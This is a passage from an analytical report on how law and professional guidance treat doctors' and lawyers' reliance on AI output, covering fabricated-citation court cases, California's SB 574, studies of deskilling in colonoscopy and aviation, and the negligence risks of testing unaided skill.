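The patient may not be able to sue the maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst after a doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label, in a patient whose type of artery disease the label excluded. The US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval barred the patient's claims over the catheter's design and labeling. Second Look and PowerLook both received that kind of approval. Products cleared through 510(k) get much less protection, so the 2020 reclassification may have made it easier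 for patients to sue the makers of newer mammography software.

### When the label conflicts with an unaided first read

A department may want radiologists to decide before they see the AI output, but its software may be labeled for concurrent use. Hiding the output at the start could then count as departing from the label, even though it is meant to make the reading safer. The risk seems small in the United States, because the radiologist still reads the images with the output visible afterward, which is arguably concurrent use, and because a patient would struggle to show that an extra reading harmed her.

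Once the AI Act's duty applies, a European hospital should be more careful and ask the maker, before buying the software, to confirm in writing that the instructions allow an unaided first read. If the maker refuses, the hospital can ask for evidence that the delay would be unsafe, or choose a product whose instructions permit both orders.

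## Professional rules that require AI output to be verified

The FDA can restrict the company that sells a device but not the doctor who uses it. State medical boards, which do not regulate the tool, can discipline the doctor, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' report *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Bar associations and courts have similar power over lawyers.

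Professional bodies in both fields now tell their members to check AI output before relying on it. Checking can mean a one-minute search or a full day's work, and some checks leave no record to inspect later.

### Three duties

Suppose an AI tool tells a lawyer that her client has sued too late, and cites a court decision. She could check three things:

1. The decision exists. She finds it in a law database.
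2. The decision supports the claim. She reads it and confirms that it sets the time limit the AI described.
3. The conclusion is right. She works out for herself, from the law and the client's file, whether the client sued too late.

Another lawyer could repeat the first two checks years later and get the same answer. The third check leaves much less evidence, but it is the only one designed to catch what the AI left out. For example, if the limitation period did not run while the client was a child and the AI omitted that exception, the lawyer could read the cited decision carefully and still give the wrong advice.

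Doctors face the same problem when an AI recommends a drug and cites a real guideline that supports it, but the patient's kidneys are too weak to tolerate the drug.

### What medical bodies ask for

FSMB comes closest to requiring the third check. It treats failing to apply human judgment to any AI output as a violation of a doctor's professional duties. A doctor who follows the AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why, and one who simply does what it recommends may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

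A board would find this hard to enforce, because a doctor who follows the AI only has to be "prepared to provide" a rationale, and she can think of one after a complaint arrives. A doctor who departs from the AI should document her reason, so disagreeing takes more work, although FSMB also wants the file to show how any output was used. FSMB adds that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that the AI's advice would not meet the standard of care. That is too narrow, because two treatments can both be acceptable and the doctor may think hers is better for this patient.

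FSMB also expects doctors to offer a reasonable interpretation of how an opaque tool reached its answer, but with many tools any interpretation would be a guess. A board would learn more by asking the doctor why the answer suited the patient.

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand put most of the checking on the department instead. In their joint advice, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), they recommend that a department test a tool on its own patients' scans before using it, re-evaluate it at least once a year, and not assume that a new version will work as well locally. An investigator can easily ask for those test reports, but they won't show whether a particular radiologist checked a particular scan. Brady and colleagues recognize that radiologists may stop verifying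 a tool that is usually right, and they recommend training, feedback and measuring how accurate the radiologist and the AI are together.

One of their monitoring methods compares the AI output with the radiologist's final report, which they accept is only a substitute for the truth. If radiologists see the output first and defer to it, their reports will repeat its mistakes and the tool will look more accurate than it is. A department that records unaided first reads could compare the output with those instead.

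Other medical guidance is more general. In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires doctors to prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the treatment will meet the patient's needs. This applies whether the suggestion came from software or a colleague, and doctors can choose how to check it. The World Medical Association holds that physicians keep ultimate clinical responsibility. The American College of Physicians named competence as one of three ethical guideposts for using AI, according to ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026). These principles are so broad that an investigator could rarely tell from a patient's file whether a doctor had followed them.

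### False citations in California and London

Courts can check lawyers' work more easily, because anyone can look up a citation. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief containing invented quotations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), 21 of the brief's 23 quotations were invented. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts, checked the result for errors with other AI tools, and filed it without reading it. The opposing lawyers did not alert the court to the problem.

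The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A homeless man was challenging a council's refusal to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number for one of them belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor pointed out the false citations, the man's legal team dismissed them as "cosmetic errors".

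A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. She denied using AI, and the judge could not determine whether she had. The High Court later referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. It decided her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior.

The barrister had also written that the Housing Act requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act only permits it. The section she cited is real, so a search for false citations would not have caught this mistake.

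The High Court considered a second case in the same judgment, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one supposedly decided by the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the other cases did not contain the words attributed to them or did not support the argument. Checking only that each case existed would therefore have missed many of the errors. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools.

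The High Court of Justice held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before using it in court or to advise a client. This duty also applies when someone else did the research. The court added that publishing guidance had not been enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply.

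A public database of decisions involving AI-invented material listed nearly 2,000 cases in August 2026, though AI use was only alleged in some of them. The total is a poor measure of how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, published its advisory Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. A commentary in The Bar Examiner describes uncritical reliance on AI output as "almost certainly malpractice", but the opinion sets no fixed amount of checking. The right amount depends on the tool and the task.

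In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The law firm Joseph, Hollander & Craft advises caution until lawyers know what would count as an acceptable test.

If she checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need to check about 300 and find no errors. Even then, the result would apply only to similar contracts and the same version of the tool.

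Opinion 512 also tells lawyers not to rely solely on AI for work that calls for professional judgment. This suggests the third duty but gives no procedure for carrying it out.

### California's SB 574

Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, the same day he signed AB 1979, the medical law on independent judgment. SB 574 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers who use generative AI must take "reasonable steps" to verify its output and correct errors, and must tell the court when they have used it for a document they submit.

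A separate rule, which applies whether or not anyone used AI, bars court papers from containing any citation that a lawyer responsible for the filing "has not personally verified". Earlier versions said "personally read and verified", echoing the *Noland* judgment. Legislators removed "read" on 13 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*, so descriptions of SB 574 as requiring lawyers to read every case they cite are out of date.

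The change matters because a lawyer could now argue that she verified a citation just by finding it in a database. She must still take reasonable steps to check anything the AI wrote about the case. By signing the filing, she also certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. Together these rules should impose the first two duties, though less clearly than the word "read" would have.

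Sanctions for a false citation are weaker than they look because a lawyer can generally avoid a sanction under that section by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days after the other side or the court challenges it. Courts may have other powers to punish her, as *Noland* shows.

The ban on delegation may not secure the third duty, because it is unclear exactly what the ban forbids. According to ComplexDiscovery, California lawyer Erin Fraser points out that state courts have never settled what the practice of law includes. He worries that the ban could cover research and drafting even under a lawyer's supervision. A court might instead decide that a lawyer who reads and signs an AI draft has delegated nothing, in which case the ban would add little.

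Legislators considered a clearer rule for arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a judge. An earlier version of the bill barred them from using AI to replace their "independent analysis of the facts, law, and evidence". Legislators dropped that clause from the final text, which only bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed an earlier version of the bill, offers an AI arbitrator whose decisions a human reviews and approves. It is an open question whether that human has delegated part of the decision.

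| Rule | Binding? | What it mainly secures | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB report | No | A reason for following or rejecting the AI | The file, and the doctor's explanation |
| Radiology societies' statement | No | A department that knows its tool's accuracy | Test and monitoring reports |
| ABA Opinion 512 | No | Checking suited to the tool and task | Notes of the checks or test run, if the lawyer kept them |
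| *Ayinde* | Yes, in England and Wales | Research checked against authoritative sources | The citations themselves |
| SB 574 | Yes, from January 2027 | Real citations and accurate AI output | The citations themselves |

The easiest rules to enforce secure only the first two duties. None of the five requires a professional to record a view before seeing the AI output.

### How many errors get through

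A small error rate per citation becomes a large one per document. If a brief has n citations, each has a chance e of being false, and the lawyer's checks catch a share c of the false ones, then:

chance of at least one false citation = 1 − [1 − e × (1 − c)]ⁿ

If a brief has 40 citations, each with a 2% chance of being false, and nobody checks them, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Checks that catch 95% of the errors reduce the rate per citation to 0.1% and the chance for the whole brief to about 4%. A firm that files 500 such briefs a year would still file about 20 with a false citation. To get the chance below 1% per brief, its checks would have to catch almost 99% of errors.

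The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but the two court cases suggest that they cluster. If they do, fewer briefs will contain a false citation than the formula predicts, but those that do will contain many. Clusters should be easier to find, because a lawyer who discovers one invented case has good reason to check the other citations.

Checking that cited cases exist does not catch real cases that the AI has misdescribed. If each of the 40 citations has an independent 5% chance of being misdescribed, there is an 87% chance that the brief contains at least one such error.

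Better tools reduce the risk but also make people less careful. With no checking, a tool with an error rate of 0.1% would give the same 4% chance of a false citation per brief. A lawyer would have to look up about 1,000 of its citations to find one false one, and few people stay alert for that long. Software that looks up every citation in an official database is better suited to this checking. The lawyer in *Noland* instead asked other AI tools to look for errors, but their answers also needed checking.

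### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Suppose AI saves a lawyer eight hours on a 40-citation brief, but she needs one minute to confirm that each case exists and another 15 to read it properly. Checking all 40 cases then takes ten hours and 40 minutes, so she would have finished sooner without the AI.

SB 574 could also make checking more expensive. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*, which analyzes an earlier version, objects that requiring personal verification would prevent the lawyer who signs a filing from delegating citation checks to junior staff. The final wording may be a little more flexible because it refers to "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading", which could include a junior lawyer on the case but probably not a paralegal.

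Part of this objection is wrong, because a careful lawyer working without AI would also have read the important cases. If part of the eight hours she saved came from not reading them, she was never entitled to that part.

She can also check some cases more closely than others. If the argument depends on eight of the 40 cases, she could read those in full, spend three minutes on the relevant passage in each of the others, and confirm that all 40 exist. That takes four hours and 16 minutes, which keeps almost half of the time saved. Under SB 574 she could not skip any citation entirely.

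Brady and colleagues propose deciding where checking matters most by considering how often an error occurs, whether anyone is likely to notice it, whether someone will then correct it, and how much harm it does if no one does. Suppose AI drafts 10,000 clinic letters. Five hundred contain a clumsy but harmless mistake, and staff fix 450 of them. Ten contain a wrong drug dose, and staff fix five. The five remaining wrong doses matter far more than the 50 clumsy sentences, so the clinic should check every dose against the prescription and only a sample of the rest. FSMB and the ABA likewise support closer scrutiny for riskier uses.

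Scaling works less well for the third duty. A doctor can check a dose in seconds, but to find out whether the AI overlooked a better drug, she has to think through the patient's treatment from the beginning. A department could reserve that work for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

### Professional guidance in a negligence claim

Guidance can help a court decide what a careful professional would have done, but it does not settle the case. In England, the claimant's expert would cite the guidance and the defendant would have to explain why she departed from it, though she may have had a good reason. A lawyer who followed the guidance could still lose if her advice was indefensible under *Bolitho*.

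American courts generally treat lawyers' ethics rules in a similar way. Under the ABA's Model Rules, breaking a rule does not by itself give a client a claim or create a presumption of negligence, though it may be evidence of a breach of duty. Opinion 512 only interprets those rules, so it carries less weight, but an expert can still rely on it.

JD Supra makes a similar point about the report from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which is not binding but carries weight because the federation represents 71 boards with power over doctors' licenses. A patient's expert could cite the report against a doctor who accepted an AI recommendation and cannot say why. The doctor's expert might answer that few competent doctors could give a separate reason for every output they accept. If the patient came to no harm, a board could still discipline the doctor, but a court could not award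 damages.

SB 574 may have more force because it is a statute and, like AB 1979, could create a presumption of negligence. Whether it does would depend on whom it was meant to protect. Clients could quote its author, Senator Thomas Umberg, who said it "protects those receiving legal services". Lawyers would reply that the citation rule is meant to protect courts, since it appears among the rules on court papers. Complying with SB 574 is not a safe harbor, because the law expressly preserves the duty to be competent and diligent.

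A court sanction also does not mean that the client has a claim against the lawyer. The judge in *Ayinde* said it would have been negligent to use AI text without checking it, but his order compensated the council. The client, a homeless man, had already been given accommodation, so he would have struggled to prove a loss.

A harder case would be a brief with no false citations. Suppose a lawyer reads all 40 cases in an AI draft and confirms that each supports the argument. But the AI has missed a recent appeal decision that strongly favored her client, and the client loses. Her notes prove that she met the first two duties, but the client's expert will ask whether a competent lawyer would have run her own search. If a simple search would have found the decision, she was probably negligent. The client would then have to prove that the decision would have made a difference. In most American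 states he must show that he would probably have won, while an English court can award a share of the damages for losing a real chance of winning.

The lawyer would be better protected if she had written down the legal question, her provisional answer and the results of her own search before she opened the AI draft. If her search had also missed the decision, her expert could at least argue that the decision was hard to find.

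## Scheduling regular practice without AI

A lawyer can run her own search before opening an AI draft only if she still knows how to search. To catch the software's mistakes, a radiologist likewise has to be able to read a scan without it. One proposal is that professionals work without AI at set intervals, which would give them practice and show their employer whether they still have the skill.

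### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at colonoscopy?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of skill loss. The study followed 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centers that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the centers adopted the software to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

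Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference, but other things had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the software arrived. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or the pace of work had changed.

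The software turned on and off automatically by date, so the doctors as a group did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If the decline was real, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it, so one day a month seems unlikely to be enough.

Two later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

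| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it, though the results don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points in either. In Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), one center had AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors can improve a good deal in three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

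Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI for some patients and fading once the AI is removed. That would be more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and extra practice might not fix it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

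### Which skills pilots lose

Airlines have worried about this for longer, because pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding, encourages airlines to have pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and perhaps entire flights. The captain decides when, based on factors such as the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The agency advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

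The FAA also cautions that pilots may know the standard hand-flying exercises so well that the exercises don't show their true skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced without either the autopilot or the flight director, which works out the control movements for the pilot. Most of the 16 still scanned their instruments and handled the plane well.

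The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. None of the 16 practiced navigating by the older radio beacons alone. When they had to do so in the simulator, they missed five of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet.

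Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not show how good the pilots had been before. But they cite a 1971 experiment that retested pilots after four months without flying and also found that well-learned hand-eye skills lasted while cognitive skills faded. They also linked performance on the cognitive tasks to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying, and concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they supervise the automation actively.

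When a radiologist catches an AI error, she is doing something close to noticing that an instrument has failed. If the comparison holds, she should practice on whole cases without hints, so that she has to decide where to look as well as interpret what she sees. Likewise, a lawyer should research a question from scratch instead of checking a list of citations. A department that already requires an unaided first read of every case gives its staff this practice daily, as long as they take the first read seriously.

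### Three ways to practice

No trial has established how often professionals need to work unaided. The frequencies here are starting points for a department that wants to try:

| Arrangement | How often | Feedback | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live cases with AI off | One session a month | The patient's eventual diagnosis, sometimes years later | None for individuals; the department investigates if its overall detection rate falls |
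| Live cases with AI revealed afterward | A random tenth of cases | The same day, once someone has settled any disagreement | None; a colleague reviews every finding the reader missed |
| Test set with known answers | 60 cases twice a year | Case by case, as soon as the reader finishes | A score below which the reader takes another set |

Switching the AI off is the best rehearsal for a computer failure, but it is the only arrangement in which a patient goes without the software. Urgent cases should be exempt. Departments should choose the sessions at random, because doctors who picked their easiest lists would learn little about their own skill. Captains can sensibly pick a quiet flight because their main aim is practice.

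Practice without AI is hardest to schedule for trainees. They may need it most, but in Norway their patients also benefited most from AI, which helped trainees find a sizeable polyp in 7.6 more patients per 100 colonoscopies. Experienced doctors' patients had no measurable benefit. A hospital could reasonably let experienced doctors practice with the AI off and have trainees do so only with a supervisor in the room.

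Revealing the AI output afterward suits X-rays and scans, because the images remain available. In colonoscopy, software could find a missed polyp on the recording, but removing it would take a second procedure. Instead, a colleague could watch the AI's marks on a separate screen and point out any missed polyp before the doctor moves on.

A law firm could have each associate research one question a month without AI, then give the AI the same question and ask a partner to compare the two answers. Agreement with the AI would be a poor standard for judging the associate's work.

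### Why a department needs test sets

In breast screening, live cases are almost useless for detecting a decline in one person. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, a reader has to read about 8,600 mammograms to meet 60 cancers. If she catches 48 of them, her sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.10

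A reader who reads mammograms from 5,000 women a year needs about 21 months to encounter 60 cancers. If she reads only a tenth of them without AI, she needs 17 years to encounter that many in her unaided reading. A department would need to compare two periods with about 290 cancers each, or more than 41,000 mammograms per period, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

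Test sets can provide this evidence faster. The NHS scheme PERFORMS sends every breast screening reader 60 test cases twice a year. If half of them showed cancer, a reader would see 60 cancers in 120 cases instead of 8,600, and the organizers would already know the answers. At a minute a case, this would take two hours a year. A set read without AI measures a reader's own skill, while tests with planted AI errors measure how far the software sways her.

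The margin of error on her score would still be ten points, so the pass mark needs care. If it were 45 of the 60 cancers, a reader whose true sensitivity is 80% would fail by chance about 13% of the time, and one who had slipped to 70% would pass about 24% of the time. If everyone who failed took another set of the same size, fewer than 2% of the good readers would fail both sets, but only 58% of those who had slipped would fail both. A low score is therefore a reason to offer more testing and training.

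Groups are easier to monitor than individual readers. If ten readers each read the same 60 cancers, their 600 readings are enough to detect an average fall of five or six points from one year to the next, provided the two years' sets are equally hard. A national scheme can check this by comparing how hundreds of other readers did on each set.

PERFORMS cannot yet show whether AI erodes skill, since NHS breast screening has barely used AI outside studies. But it has readers' earlier scores as a baseline, so its organizers could compare changes in unaided scores at the centers in the EDITH trial with changes elsewhere. However, people concentrate more when they know they are taking a test. If the Polish doctors' problem was inattention, they might have done well on a test set, which is a good reason to sample some live cases too.

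Colonoscopy departments can learn more from live cases, because doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of patients. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate as large as the one in Poland, a department would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before it adopted AI and another 820 from afterward. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. In Mori, Kopylov and colleagues' *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, the European endoscopy society recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after a department adopts AI. The society suggests that a period without AI might be necessary to see its effect on doctors' skill, and that departments consider withdrawing AI that has unwanted effects.

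### Is it negligent to switch the AI off?

Suppose a hospital turns off its polyp-detection software one day a month. On one of those days, a doctor misses a flat polyp in a patient who has bowel cancer two years later. The patient can claim that the doctor searched carelessly, as he could in a hospital without AI. He can also claim that the hospital was careless to switch off a tool that might have found the polyp.

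At present the second claim would probably fail, because colonoscopy without AI is still ordinary care. According to Zhou, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on AI-assisted colonoscopy in 2025 because of very low certainty about its long-term benefits. Her unit at Stanford tried a tool for three months, saw no improvement and did not keep it. Budzyń and colleagues also treated colonoscopy with and without AI as routine, which was part of the reason patients in the Polish trial did not have to consent.

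His lawyers would reply that this hospital bought the tool because it expected to find more polyps, then turned it off for a reason that didn't benefit him. They could cite a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials, also in Zhou's review, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it. In England, *Bolitho* would require the hospital's experts to weigh his loss against the benefit to later patients. That would be fairly easy if an experienced doctor had examined him, since the Norwegian results suggest the patient lost little. An examination by an unsupervised trainee would be much harder to defend, as would any unaided session once nearly every hospital uses an effective tool, for the same reason that the tugs needed radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

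Doctors already learn by treating patients, and the courts accept this on strict terms. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal held a junior doctor to the standard of his post, with no allowance for inexperience. He had put a catheter into the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby. He escaped liability because he had asked a senior colleague to check it, but the colleague missed the mistake and was held negligent. By analogy, a hospital may let a doctor practice working without AI, but the patient is still entitled to competent care.

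Consent would not solve the problem. A patient who agrees to be examined without AI accepts the risks of a careful examination, including that the doctor may miss something, but does not agree to carelessness. English law would not let the hospital use a consent form to exclude liability for negligently injuring him. The Supreme Court of California took a similar view in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), refusing to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission.

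Telling patients that their colonoscopy will be done without AI is still worthwhile. An English doctor may have to mention AI-assisted colonoscopy if it is a reasonable alternative, and a patient who was never told could argue that he would have asked for a day when AI was available. The hospital should let patients choose AI without losing their place in the queue.

A later AI check removes most of the difficulty for images. If the software reads the mammogram after the radiologist does and before the woman gets her result, she waits at most a few hours longer and gains an independent opinion. The hospital should have someone other than the radiologist settle any disagreement. If the check runs a month later as an audit, it may still help her, but the hospital has to recall her promptly if the audit finds something.

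### An employer that never tests unaided skill

Suppose a hospital's radiologists have used AI on every chest scan for four years. The software fails for two days, and a radiologist reading without it misses a tumor. A court would hold her to the standard of a reasonable radiologist and make no allowance for her being out of practice. If she fell short of that standard, an NHS trust would pay for her negligence, and the patient would not need to prove anything about testing.

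A claim that the hospital failed to test the radiologist matters more in the United States, where the radiologist may be independent of the hospital. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that hospitals owe patients a duty of their own to select and retain competent doctors and to oversee patient care. The patient could argue that a hospital cannot oversee a radiologist's work if it never measures the radiologist's skill.

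The hospital could no longer call the risk unforeseeable after Budzyń and colleagues published their results in August 2025. The European endoscopy society's advice covers a different specialty and carries a disclaimer that it does not set a legal standard of care, but an expert could still cite it as evidence of what careful departments do. The hospital would struggle to argue that a test taking two hours a year costs too much. Its best defence on breach may be that few other hospitals test unaided skill either, and that researchers still disagree about whether AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

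Causation is a bigger obstacle for the patient. If the radiologist's sensitivity had slipped from 80% to 70%, she would have failed the test described earlier about 76% of the time, so the patient could show that the hospital would probably have found the decline. But training that restored her to 80% would have let her catch only a third of the tumors she misses at 70%, so she would probably have missed this one anyway. For these averages alone to show that training would probably have prevented the miss, her sensitivity would have to have fallen below 60%. With a smaller decline, the patient would need evidence about the tumor itself, such as a panel of unaided radiologists who nearly all see it on the original scan.
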